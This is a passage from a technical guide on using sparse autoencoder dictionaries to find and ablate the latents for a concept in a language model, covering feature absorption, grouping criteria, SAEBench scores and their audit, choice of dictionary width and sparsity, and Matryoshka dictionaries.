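They applied this account to the first-letter task in 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. Of the latents that absorbed a letter, 99.99% were not nested with the letter's main latent in either direction, and about half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the letter. In one dictionary, the main S latent missed 682 S tokens, and 306 of these activated a latent for the fragment "st". That latent also fires on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. So the two latents only overlap, even though the concept "starts with st" lies entirely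 within "starts with S".

A latent that fires on a large share of all text will contain many others by accident, so nesting can also appear without a meaningful hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues took pairs in which one latent contained at least 70% of another's tokens, and tested whether the narrower concept was a kind of the wider one. When the wider latent fired on under 1% of tokens, 70% of pairs passed. For instance, latents for Reuters and CNN lay under one for news media. When the wider latent fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs passed. Since 87% of nested latents lay under a wide one, an editor should ignore nesting unless the wider latent is fairly specific.

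Nested latents also had nearly perpendicular encoder directions, so a search by encoder similarity would not have paired them. The choice between the two criteria can therefore change which latents an edit affects.

### Where latents resemble taxa, and where they don't

The biological comparison is most helpful with absorption. Latent 6510 covers words that start with S but leaves out "short", so it is a paraphyletic group, like reptiles without birds. Looking at typical members of either group won't reveal the gap. A cladist would repair the group by putting the birds back, and an editor can similarly add the absorbing latents.

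The repair works less well for latents. Adding birds to the reptiles brings in only descendants of the reptiles' common ancestor, but adding the "st" latent to the S group also brings in "estanding", which doesn't start with S.

The comparison with biological classification fails on ancestry. A group of latents in a large dictionary does not descend from a latent in a small one, because the large dictionary started from its own random weights. Paulo and Belrose showed that even dictionaries of the same size can learn quite different latents if only the seed differs. Matching the group to a latent in the smaller dictionary means finding its nearest neighbour there, which is a judgement of similarity rather than descent. Latents in separately trained dictionaries have no equivalent of the shared derived traits that cladists rely on.

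Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, come closer to tracing real descent. They trained separate dictionaries at seven points during the training of two small Pythia models and matched latents from one point to the next if they fired on much the same tokens. About 50 latents in each model persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after training began. But each latent could have only one match at the next checkpoint, so a lineage could continue or end but never branch. The method can therefore show how long a latent has existed but can't show which latents share an ancestor.

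A latent can also have several parents. A tennis racket belongs under both "tennis" and "racket", and "blue square" under both "blue" and "square". In Zhang and colleagues' data, tokens starting with "tw" activated the main latents for both T and W, because those latents respond to a letter near the start of a word, not just to the first letter. In biology, something similar happens only when lineages cross. Grandien and colleagues therefore arrange concepts in a graph that allows several parents instead of in a tree.

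An editor can't ablate a latent with two parents to remove one parent without affecting the other. Methods that put each latent in exactly one group, such as Li and colleagues' clustering, don't show this overlap. If "blue square" appears only in the "blue" group, the editor can't tell from the grouping that ablating the group will also damage "square".

### Grouping latents by common effect

Latents 6510 and 1085 both supply the "starts with S" direction, although they fire on different tokens and 1085 is mostly about the word "short". Similarity and nesting give little reason to group them. An editor can see the connection by measuring how each one affects the model's spelling.

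Researchers have mostly used common effect to simplify attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents or neurons influence one another and the model's output on a particular prompt. They often combine several of these units into a "supernode", which they first did by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping. It counts two units as similar only if they have both similar causes and similar effects. This separates units with opposite effects on the output, which would weaken each other if an editor changed them together.

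*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests its groups of latents by suppressing those related to one entity, amplifying those related to another, and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. It also intervenes on other influential latents for comparison. An editor should include the same control, because changing enough influential latents might alter the answer however they were grouped.

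How latents should be grouped depends on what the groups are for. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model group the 50 most influential latents on a prompt. Its instructions forbid groups for word beginnings and other features of a token's form, because they would make the graph harder to read as a chain of ideas. An editor who wanted to remove first-letter information would need those latents. The instructions also tell the model to prefer two narrow groups to one vague one, since merging groups later is easier than recovering lost distinctions. This is also useful for editors, who may want to ablate the main latents for a concept but not the absorbing ones.

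Latents with a common effect can still represent different concepts. A latent for the Louvre and one for the Eiffel Tower might both make the model more likely to say "Paris", but ablating them together would damage the model's knowledge of the two landmarks and leave most of its knowledge of Paris intact. Shared effects on several tasks are better evidence that latents represent the same concept than a large shared effect on one task.

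Measuring latents one at a time can also miss those that can substitute for each other. If either of two latents is enough for the model to spell a word, ablating just one may change nothing. Stecher and colleagues found a similar gap with larger groups of latents in Pythia-160M. Tested one at a time, as is usual, the 51 persistent latents seemed no more important than narrow latents that fired about as often. Ablating all 51 together raised the model's loss by 0.90, while ablating 52 of the narrow ones together had almost no effect (−0.01). The difference was smaller in Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.24 respectively. An editor should therefore test a proposed group as a whole, even after choosing its members individually.

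### Which criterion suits which edit

| Aim of the edit | Criterion to rely on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Change one measurable behaviour, such as spelling | Common effect | It finds absorbing latents that are neither similar nor nested |
| Remove a subject in all its uses, such as hazardous biology | Firing on labelled cases, then common effect on several tasks | No single behaviour covers the subject |
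| Remove a general concept but keep some of its kinds | Nesting | It shows which specific latents to leave alone |
| Remove a structure that the dictionary has divided arbitrarily | Similarity | The individual latents have no separate meaning to preserve |

For most ablations, common effect should be the deciding criterion, because the edit is meant to change what the model does. Latents that affect different behaviours don't belong in the same edit, even if they look alike. An edit may need to ablate two dissimilar latents if the model can use either one.

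Similarity and nesting are still useful for proposing candidates because they take much less compute. They also work when the model can't easily show the concept in its answers. For example, a small model may represent a medical condition internally but fail at any question about it, so ablation would have no correct answers to disrupt. The editor then has to rely on which latents fire on labelled examples and accept more uncertainty about whether the group is right.

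### Finding the latents for one concept

The following procedure adapts the one Chanin and colleagues used to measure absorption. It starts from a human concept and finds the main latents by checking which ones fire on labelled cases. It then finds the latents that absorb the exceptions by checking which ones share an effect with the main latents.

The first step is to label inputs that contain the concept and inputs that don't, and to set some aside for testing. The negative examples should reflect the text the edit will run on, not just supply an equal number of convenient contrasts. Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule to describe the main latent for the letter B. The rule scored 0.93 on a balanced sample of held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The most important negative examples are near misses such as "getBean" and "listBox", where the latent also fired even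 though the B comes later in the token.

The next step is to train a linear probe on the model's activations. The probe gives a direction $w$ for the concept and shows which cases the model represents clearly enough to be worth trying to edit.

The next step is to find the main latents by k-sparse probing. This method trains a probe on the whole dictionary with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, keeps the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trains a new probe on those alone. The value of $k$ increases by one until the extra latent raises F1 by less than 0.03.

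One layer-0 dictionary has a real split for the letter L, with one latent for lowercase (7112) and another for capital (7657). Adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, adding a second latent made little difference. Chanin and colleagues don't regard the L split as a defect, since some tasks need a single latent for the letter and others need the two cases kept apart. An editor who wants to remove the letter altogether needs both latents.

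Only latents with positive probe weights should be included in the group to ablate. A latent that fires only on other letters can have a large negative weight, because it also helps the probe classify. Zeroing it would remove something other than the target concept.

After choosing the main latents, the next step is to list the inputs on which none of them fires and check each one with the probe. If the probe detects the concept there, another part of the dictionary or the reconstruction error must be carrying it. If the probe doesn't detect it either, the model may hardly represent the concept on that input. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the main latent for B missed many Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", but no other latent had absorbed them, and the model represented their first letter only weakly.

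For the remaining cases, ablate each active latent in turn, as in the spelling experiments, and keep those that strongly affect the model's answer and point partly along the probe. Chanin and colleagues also suggest a quicker version that needs no ablation and works at any layer. For a probe direction of length one, it computes the share of the concept that latent $i$ supplies:

$$s_i = \frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot w)}{a \cdot w}.$$

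The latent counts as absorbing if $s_i$ exceeds a chosen threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set at 40%. An editor can also add up the shares of several latents to catch cases where no single one dominates, and can use the same formula to find main latents that fire too weakly to carry the whole concept. The formula doesn't show that the model uses these latents, so it's worth confirming a sample of the results by ablation.

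In a TopK dictionary, the main latent's input provides another clue. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 20 latents active at a time, this input was still positive on 85–96% of the tokens where a more specific latent fired but the main one didn't, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The main latent had usually detected something, but other latents had outranked it.

The list of absorbing latents can be very long. Most of those Zhang and colleagues found were for single words or stems, often including translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each accounted for only about 1% of the main latent's misses, but together they accounted for 50–71%.

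### A worked example with 1,000 cases

All the numbers in this example are invented, apart from the cosine of 0.12, which comes from the "short" latent. Suppose that an editor has 1,000 cases of a target concept and 9,000 other inputs:

| Latents | Target cases covered | Other inputs on which they fire |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 700 | 30 |
| Split partner | 200 | 10 |
| Forty absorbing latents, together | 80 | 80 |
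| None | 20 | – |

No input appears in more than one row. For simplicity, we assume that each target case contains one unit of the concept's direction $w$, all supplied by the latent that covers that case. The main latent and its partner point exactly along $w$, while each absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.12 with $w$.

If an input counts as detected whenever any of the chosen latents fires, the main latent alone has an F1 of 0.81. Adding its split partner raises this to 0.93, a gain of 0.12, which is well above the threshold of 0.03. Adding one absorbing latent, which covers two more cases, raises F1 by about 0.0001. Adding all forty would raise it by only about 0.005, because they bring in as many false detections as correct ones. K-sparse probing would therefore stop at two latents, and the editor would find the other forty only by examining the 100 missed cases.

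The editor now has four options:

| Edit | Target cases cleared | Length removed from each absorbed case | Other inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the main latent | 700 | 0 | 30 |
| Ablate the main latent and its partner | 900 | 0 | 40 |
| Ablate all 42 latents | 980 | 8.3 | 120 |
| Ablate those two, and subtract only $w$ from the forty | 980 | 1 | 120 |

Ablating the split partner is clearly worth doing, because it clears 200 more cases and changes only ten other inputs. Whether to ablate the absorbing latents is harder to decide. An absorbing latent whose cosine with the concept is 0.12 must make a contribution of length $1/0.12 \approx 8.3$ to supply one full unit of the concept. Ablating it removes the unit the editor wanted to remove, along with a much larger component that represents something else, such as the meaning of the word. Ablating the absorbing latents has the same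 effect on the 80 other inputs where they fire.

The last option subtracts only the part of each absorbing latent's contribution that lies along the concept's direction:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\,d_i - \sum_{j \in \text{absorbing}} f_j\,(d_j \cdot w)\,w.$$

This clears the same 980 cases but leaves the rest of the word intact. It still affects the 80 inputs that don't contain the concept. Their activations have no net component along $w$, so subtracting a unit pushes them one unit in the opposite direction. The editor could avoid this by subtracting only when the probe detects the concept, although the edit would then depend on the probe as much as on the dictionary.

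Main latents are usually less clean than the example suggests. The cosine between latent 6510 and the "starts with S" probe is only about 0.6, so ablating the latent removes about 1.3 units orthogonal to the probe for each unit along it. The main latent may also carry only part of the concept on some inputs. If it supplied only 22% of the concept on 100 of its 700 cases, as the parent latent did on one input in the toy data, ablating it would leave most of the concept in place on those 100, but a count of the cases on which it fires would still include them as covered.

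The figure of 980 will probably also be lower on new cases. The main latent and its partner respond to a general pattern, so they should still cover about 90% of them. But each absorbing latent covers only two cases, perhaps two forms of a single word, and a new word may have an absorbing latent that isn't on the list. An editor working on first letters can check every token in the vocabulary, but nobody can list every case in advance for a subject like dangerous pathogens, so the test set should contain names that were not used in the search.

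No choice of latents covers the last 20 cases. The concept may lie in the reconstruction error there, or be spread across so many latents that none meets the threshold. To remove it from those cases too, an editor has to change the activation directly or use another dictionary.

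## Choosing the size and sparsity of the dictionary

Public collections offer several dictionaries for the same layer of a model. Gemma Scope, for example, has dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that range from about 16,000 to a million latents. Searching each one for a concept's latents takes a lot of work, so an editor would like to know beforehand which widths and L0 values allow clean edits. Most of the evidence comes from SAEBench, the standard set of scores for comparing dictionaries. Two of its scores test ablation directly, but Chanin's audit found both unreliable, which weakens much of what SAEBench seemed to show about width.

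### Scores that test an edit

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates the edit with which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, so that it learns gender as well as profession. They then zero a fixed number of latents, choosing those that contribute most to a separate probe for gender, and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

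$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. Suppose that accuracy is 65% before the ablation and 80% after it, and that the best classifier reaches 95%. SCR is then $15/30 = 0.5$. If the ablation also destroys information about professions and accuracy falls to 59%, SCR is −0.2.

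Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. It uses one probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and zeroes the latents that matter most to one class at a time. Let $D_{ij}$ be the fall in accuracy of the probe for class $j$ when the latents for class $i$ are zero. Then

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}.$$

Here is an invented example with three classes:

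| Latents set to zero | Fall for accountant probe | Fall for architect probe | Fall for attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Architect | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Attorney | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The probes for the targeted classes lose 0.24 on average and the others lose 0.04, so TPP is 0.20. The first average measures completeness and the second measures isolation, but TPP is only the difference between them. An edit with average losses of 0.34 and 0.14 would also score 0.20, although it does much more damage to the other classes.

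RAVEL, the test that tries to change the country of Paris but not its language, replaces an attribute instead of removing it. It runs "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the dictionary and copies some of Tokyo's latent values into those for Paris, using a trained mask to select which ones. The cause score measures how often the targeted attribute changes, the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two. Two large Gemma Scope dictionaries have disentanglement scores of about 0.70, while a method with more trainable parameters reaches 0.87.

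### What changes with width

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 dictionaries on one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M. The dictionaries covered seven designs and had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0 ranging from 20 to about 1,000. They trained all the dictionaries for a given layer on the same text in the same order.

Wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, so the language model's predictions worsened less when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Their latents were also easier to describe, as measured by an interpretability score. To produce the score, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples, then uses the description to predict which other passages activate it.

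SCR, like absorption, mostly got worse as dictionaries got wider. The main exception was again the nested Matryoshka design, whose absorption worsened only slightly and whose SCR generally improved. SCR also improved for ReLU dictionaries between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although they started with the lowest scores. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which go up to a million latents, absorption, SCR and TPP all worsened with width.

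Most designs still had lower SCR with 65,000 latents than with 16,000 when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500. They ran this test because they mostly report results for 20 ablated latents, which is 0.5% of the smallest dictionary but only 0.03% of the largest. That difference alone could have lowered SCR in the wider dictionaries. If a wide dictionary splits gender over 60 latents, for example, zeroing 20 will leave much of it in place.

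Chanin's measurements of two public Gemma Scope dictionaries give a less consistent picture. These are averages over five runs:

| Latents ablated | SCR with 16,000 latents | SCR with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

The narrower dictionary does clearly better with 10 latents ablated and slightly worse with 100 or more. One would expect this if the wider dictionary spreads each concept over more latents. This comparison covers only one pair of dictionaries, but it shows that the preferred width can depend on how many latents the editor is willing to ablate.

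The training budget could also explain part of the decline. Every SAEBench dictionary was trained on 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 80, each latent fires an average of about 10 million times during training in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, but only about 600,000 times in a dictionary of 65,536. Most scores for the dictionaries with 16,000 latents had nearly levelled off by 50 million tokens, so undertraining is probably not the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues still warn that the largest dictionaries may need more training.

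### How sparse the code should be

No single L0 was best on every score. Codes with a low L0 were often easier to interpret, while a higher L0 improved reconstruction, TPP and RAVEL and reduced absorption. SCR was often best at intermediate values. TPP and RAVEL were best at an L0 above 400, but Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They suspect that a very sparse code forces several concepts into each active latent, as in the "blue square" example.

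The best L0 also depends on the SAE's design. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new design did best on a large set of probing tasks with 320 active latents, at widths of both 16,000 and 32,000. On SAEBench, 320 was among the best settings but not always the best. An L0 of 50 to 150 is a reasonable starting point, but higher values are also worth considering.

Synthetic data make it easier to see what L0 does to individual latents, because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a test bed with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 family trees, in which a child feature can occur only with its parent and two siblings never occur together. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and about 34 are present at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of only 4,096 latents, because they assume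 that a language model always has more features than its dictionary has latents.

As L0 rose from 15 to 45, the latents fired on more of the inputs that contained their features, but also on more that didn't. Ablating a latent may therefore fall short on completeness when L0 is low, because the feature stays in place wherever the latent fails to fire, and on isolation when L0 is high, because the edit also changes inputs without the feature. The best dictionaries reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the same activations. These L0 values don't carry over to a language model, where nobody knows how many features are present at once.

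Reconstruction error was a poor guide to the quality of the latents. The Matching Pursuit design chooses its active latents one at a time, picking whichever best fits what the earlier ones left over. It reconstructed the activations better than any other design, but its latents matched the true features poorly. Choosing the width or L0 with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore give an editor a worse dictionary.

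### Testing SCR and TPP against known features

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on this synthetic data, using five designs at seven L0 values, and compared their scores with their true quality. Chanin measured true quality by matching latents one to one with true features to maximize total cosine similarity, then averaging the similarity across the pairs. The table gives each score's rank correlation with this measure. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the dictionaries by score gives the same order as ranking them by true quality, and −1 means that it gives the reverse order.

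| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

TPP is unrelated to quality at 10 latents, the audit's standard setting. It tracks quality better at 500, but at every setting it correlates negatively with a second measure of quality, which tests whether latents fire on the right inputs. SCR is useful at 10 latents but badly misleading at 500.

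Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features. With 10 ablations, its SCR was lower than that of 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries, possibly because the number of ablations was fixed. A perfect dictionary needs only one latent for each feature, so zeroing ten latents to remove one feature can also remove nine others that the classifier was using correctly. This would also help explain why SCR becomes more misleading as the number of ablations rises. If this explanation is right, the problem is ablating a fixed number of latents, and an editor who ablates only the right ones could still learn a lot from the result.

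In a separate test, Chanin tracked four dictionaries of 32,768 latents while they trained on Gemma-2-2B. With 50 or more ablations, both scores fell during training. With the standard 10 ablations, SCR still fell for two of the four dictionaries. Chanin takes this as a sign that the scores are faulty. That inference is weaker than the one from synthetic data, because the training loss rewards absorption and composition, so longer training could actually make a dictionary worse for ablation. However, RAVEL disentanglement rose throughout training, which suggests that at least one kind of edit became cleaner.

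The audit also measured noise by scoring one Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 latents five times with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest difference between two dictionaries, each scored once, that chance would rarely produce:

| Score | Average | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
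| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP at 10 latents, the same calculation gives about 0.04, which is larger than the average score of 0.025. A single run at that setting therefore provides almost no evidence about which of two dictionaries is better.

RAVEL disentanglement varies very little from run to run, but the two scores it averages are both noisy. They must therefore move in opposite directions, with some runs changing more of the targeted attributes and others preserving more of the rest. These runs have about the same average, but an editor who cares more about completeness than isolation, or the reverse, would prefer some to others.

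The audit is limited because its synthetic features are all single directions, with family trees much simpler than the relationships between concepts in language. Its results also depend on the test bed. When Chanin changed how often features occurred or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with quality at 10 latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. TPP did much better, at +0.65 to +0.77. But each variant had only nine dictionaries, of which five were trained, three were deliberately damaged and one was perfect. The TPP figures include all nine, while the SCR figures include only the five trained ones.

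Every synthetic dictionary in the audit had 4,096 latents, and every dictionary in the training experiments had 32,768. The audit therefore doesn't show whether SCR and TPP rank dictionaries of different widths correctly. But they often fail to rank dictionaries of the same width correctly, so there is little reason to trust them when width also varies.

### Which claims about width survive

| Claim | Evidence | How far to trust it |
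|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionaries reconstruct better | Reconstruction scores | Well supported, but doesn't establish cleaner edits |
| Their latents are easier to describe | Interpretability score | Fairly well supported, but tests only when latents fire |
| They absorb more | Absorption scores | Probably true, though the audit didn't cover absorption |
| They isolate concepts less well | SCR, and TPP in Gemma Scope | Not established |
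| Matryoshka improves with width | Mainly SCR | Not established, though its absorption worsens little |

An experiment in the audit shows why the interpretability score is of limited use for editing. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so each latent still fired on the right inputs but added the wrong direction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR fell to about zero. Ablating a latent subtracts its decoder direction, so a dictionary whose latents are easy to describe can still be useless for editing.

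The claim about absorption is the best supported of the claims that bear on editing. It follows from the training objective, and the two absorption measures, whatever their other problems, don't depend on SCR or TPP. An editor using a wide dictionary should therefore expect the main latents to miss more cases, and should spend more time looking for the latents that absorb those cases. Absorption scores can't show whether the edit is still worse after that search.

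RAVEL is the most promising score for comparing edits, but so far it gives little guidance on width. Karvonen and colleagues focus on absorption and SCR when they discuss width, and describe no trend for RAVEL. Chanin's two Gemma Scope dictionaries scored 0.696 with 16,000 latents and 0.706 with 65,000, whereas SCR at 10 latents favours the narrower dictionary. The difference in RAVEL scores is larger than the noise from rerunning the test, but it is small and comes from only two dictionaries. The audit also did not check RAVEL against known features, because the test needs real language.

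RAVEL scores that vary little on reruns may still not show which of two training methods is better. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each. Differences between the variants accounted for 25% of the variation in RAVEL disentanglement, and differences between training seeds for 26%. The rest came from fluctuations during training. Training only one dictionary per width could therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion about the effect of width.

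The doubts about SCR and TPP extend to other training choices. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, rescaled activations so that they were uncorrelated and varied equally in every direction. For ReLU dictionaries, this raised SCR by 54% and TPP by 372%. The TPP increase looks so large partly because the score rose from only 0.021 to 0.098. TopK dictionaries showed no significant change in either score. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short extra stage of training improved the model's predictions from the reconstruction but lowered SCR. The audit makes it hard to say whether whitening really helps ablation or the extra training really harms it. Whitening also improved the accuracy of single-latent probes by about 7% for both ReLU and TopK dictionaries, and that finding doesn't depend on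 SCR or TPP.

### Experiments that intervene at several widths

Some 2026 experiments vary dictionary width and measure an intervention's effects without using SCR or TPP. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) compared dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model, text and intervention the same. Duan added a latent's direction to the activation, then measured whether the effect was consistent across contexts and how many latents in a later layer changed for a given size of effect.

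Duan aimed to predict side effects from properties an editor can measure beforehand, such as how close a latent's direction is to its neighbours'. The predictions worked at both widths. With the smaller dictionary, the latents expected to be clean changed fewer later latents than those expected to be messy, 0.209 against 0.281 per unit of effect. With the larger dictionary, choosing latents this way helped less reliably, and the benefit was in consistency instead. This suggests that an editor should repeat any such screening after changing the width. The results don't show which width has fewer side effects. Also, adding a direction everywhere may have different effects from removing it where a latent fires.

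Counting changed latents is also a poor way to compare widths. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used dictionaries of three widths to examine what fine-tuning had changed in a model. For one task, the share of changed latents at layer 22 that counted as collateral fell from 42.5% with 16,000 latents to 26.0% with 65,000 and 12.0% with 262,000. For a mathematics task at layer 7, the share rose from 30% to 50% as width increased. The dictionary doesn't affect the fine-tuning, so these differences come from how each dictionary represents the change. An editor should therefore measure side effects with the model's outputs or with probes on its activations, which stay the same when the dictionary changes.

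*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which uses interventions to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, found little difference between widths. On mathematics problems, all four of its scores were slightly lower with 131,000 latents than with 16,000, at the same L0 of 129. One fell from 0.657 to 0.561, but the scores varied by more than 0.2 either way. Results at the two widths were strongly correlated (0.84 to 0.92). Width may matter less for some interventions than the SAEBench results suggest, though this test wasn't designed to measure how completely an edit removes a concept.

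### Choosing by trying the edit

Since no general score reliably predicts how clean an ablation will be, the safest way to choose a dictionary is to try the intended edit with several:

1. Take at least three widths of the same design for the same layer, with L0 values between 50 and 150. Add one dictionary with a higher L0 if possible.
2. Find the concept's latents separately in each dictionary, including any that absorb its exceptions. Let the number of latents differ, since a wider dictionary may need more.
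3. Make the edit and measure completeness and isolation on the same held-out inputs for every dictionary.
4. Repeat the whole test with different random seeds for the probes and the sample of inputs.
5. Ignore any difference smaller than the minimum reliable difference.

Using the same inputs in the third step also means using the same token positions. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) points out that researchers often measure an ablation where the latent fires, so two dictionaries are tested at different positions. It also found that how one treats special tokens, and whether one divides the effect by the size of the intervention, can change which dictionary appears better. The editor should decide both before looking at the results.

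For the last step, the editor can use the audit's formula. If a score has standard deviation $s$ across repeated runs and the editor runs each dictionary $n$ times, the minimum reliable difference between two averages is

$$t \, s \, \sqrt{2/n},$$

where $t$ comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the number of runs. This gives about $3.9\,s$ for one run each, if $s$ comes from five earlier runs, $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five. Chanin gives smaller multipliers for three and five runs, about 1.6 and 1.0, but these don't follow from the formula. The published thresholds apply only to the SAEBench scores, so for a new test the editor has to estimate $s$ from its own repeated runs.

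Suppose that an editor runs the edit five times at each of three widths and finds a standard deviation of 0.02 for both measures. The minimum reliable difference is then about 0.03. The results in this example are invented:

| Width | Target cases cleared | Other concepts left intact |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 65,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 262,000 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 latents reliably clears more cases, with a negligible loss in isolation. Increasing it again to 262,000 reliably worsens isolation without reliably improving completeness, so the editor should choose 65,000. If two dictionaries don't differ reliably on either measure, the one that needs fewer ablations is easier to check.

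Three widths and two measures give six comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there, the chance of at least one false difference could be as high as 26%. The editor should therefore confirm the chosen width on cases that weren't used to choose it.

Rerunning the test shows which of these dictionaries is best for the edit, and that is enough for an editor who plans to use one of them. It doesn't show that width made the difference, because another dictionary of the same width, trained with a different seed, might have done better or worse. To recommend a width to other people, a researcher would have to train several dictionaries at each width and show that results differ more between widths than between seeds.

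## Dictionaries trained to hold several levels of detail

If a dictionary held both general and specific latents, editors would not have to choose a single width. Ordinary training discourages this because a general latent that fires alongside a specific one adds to the sparsity penalty. Researchers have tried to get around this by changing the training loss, changing the shape of the dictionary, and labelling the concepts in advance.

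### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to work without the later ones. In their main dictionary, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation alone. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and finally all 65,536. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of these sizes, the loss is

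$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat a_m = \sum_{i \le m} f_i\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The last term only keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. A latent near the start of the list is used in all five reconstructions, so it lowers the loss most if it is useful on many inputs. A latent near the end is used in only one and can be specific.

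To see why this discourages absorption, take a parent direction $p$ and a child direction $c$, perpendicular and of length one. Suppose that the inner level contains the parent latent and only the outer level contains the child latent. If the child latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the full dictionary still reconstructs $p + c$ perfectly. But the inner level has no child latent, so it can rebuild only $(1-\delta)\,p$, and its squared error is

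$$\lVert p + c - (1-\delta)\,p \rVert^2 = 1 + \delta^2.$$

Full absorption doubles this error from 1 to 2. The table compares the loss on $p + c$ for an ordinary dictionary and a two-level Matryoshka dictionary, with a penalty of 0.1 times the total activation at each level:

| Share absorbed, $\delta$ | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 1.290 |
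| 0.5 | 0.162 | 1.462 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 2.141 |

The ordinary loss is lowest with full absorption, while the Matryoshka loss is lowest at an absorption share of about 0.1, where the parent latent still fires at 90% of its proper strength. The Matryoshka loss only limits absorption between latents at different levels. If the parent and child latents both first appear in the outermost group, no reconstruction contains one without the other, and absorption reduces the loss just as it does in ordinary training.

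Bussmann and colleagues found a similar contrast in trained dictionaries. On synthetic data with a known tree of features, the parent latents of an ordinary SAE stopped firing when a child feature was present, while those of the Matryoshka SAE kept firing. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not fire on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names fired on both. An editor could therefore zero the general latent and leave the name itself largely intact, which absorption makes impossible.

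For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka with BatchTopK, the same design without nesting, at 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka dictionaries had slightly worse reconstruction than ordinary ones and took about 50% longer to train. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of a Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 55% for an ordinary one, which suggests that the Matryoshka latents shared fewer components. Matryoshka dictionaries may not be better for every model, since they did no better than other designs on models trained to play chess.

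### What the inner levels cost

An inner level hedges because it is a narrow dictionary. In the calculation above, the inner error can't fall below 1 while the parent latent points exactly along $p$, because the inner level has no other latent to represent $c$. Tilting the parent latent towards the child reduces the error. With the proportions of the earlier HTML example, the latent of a one-latent inner level trained alone would tilt by the same 17° towards stylesheets.

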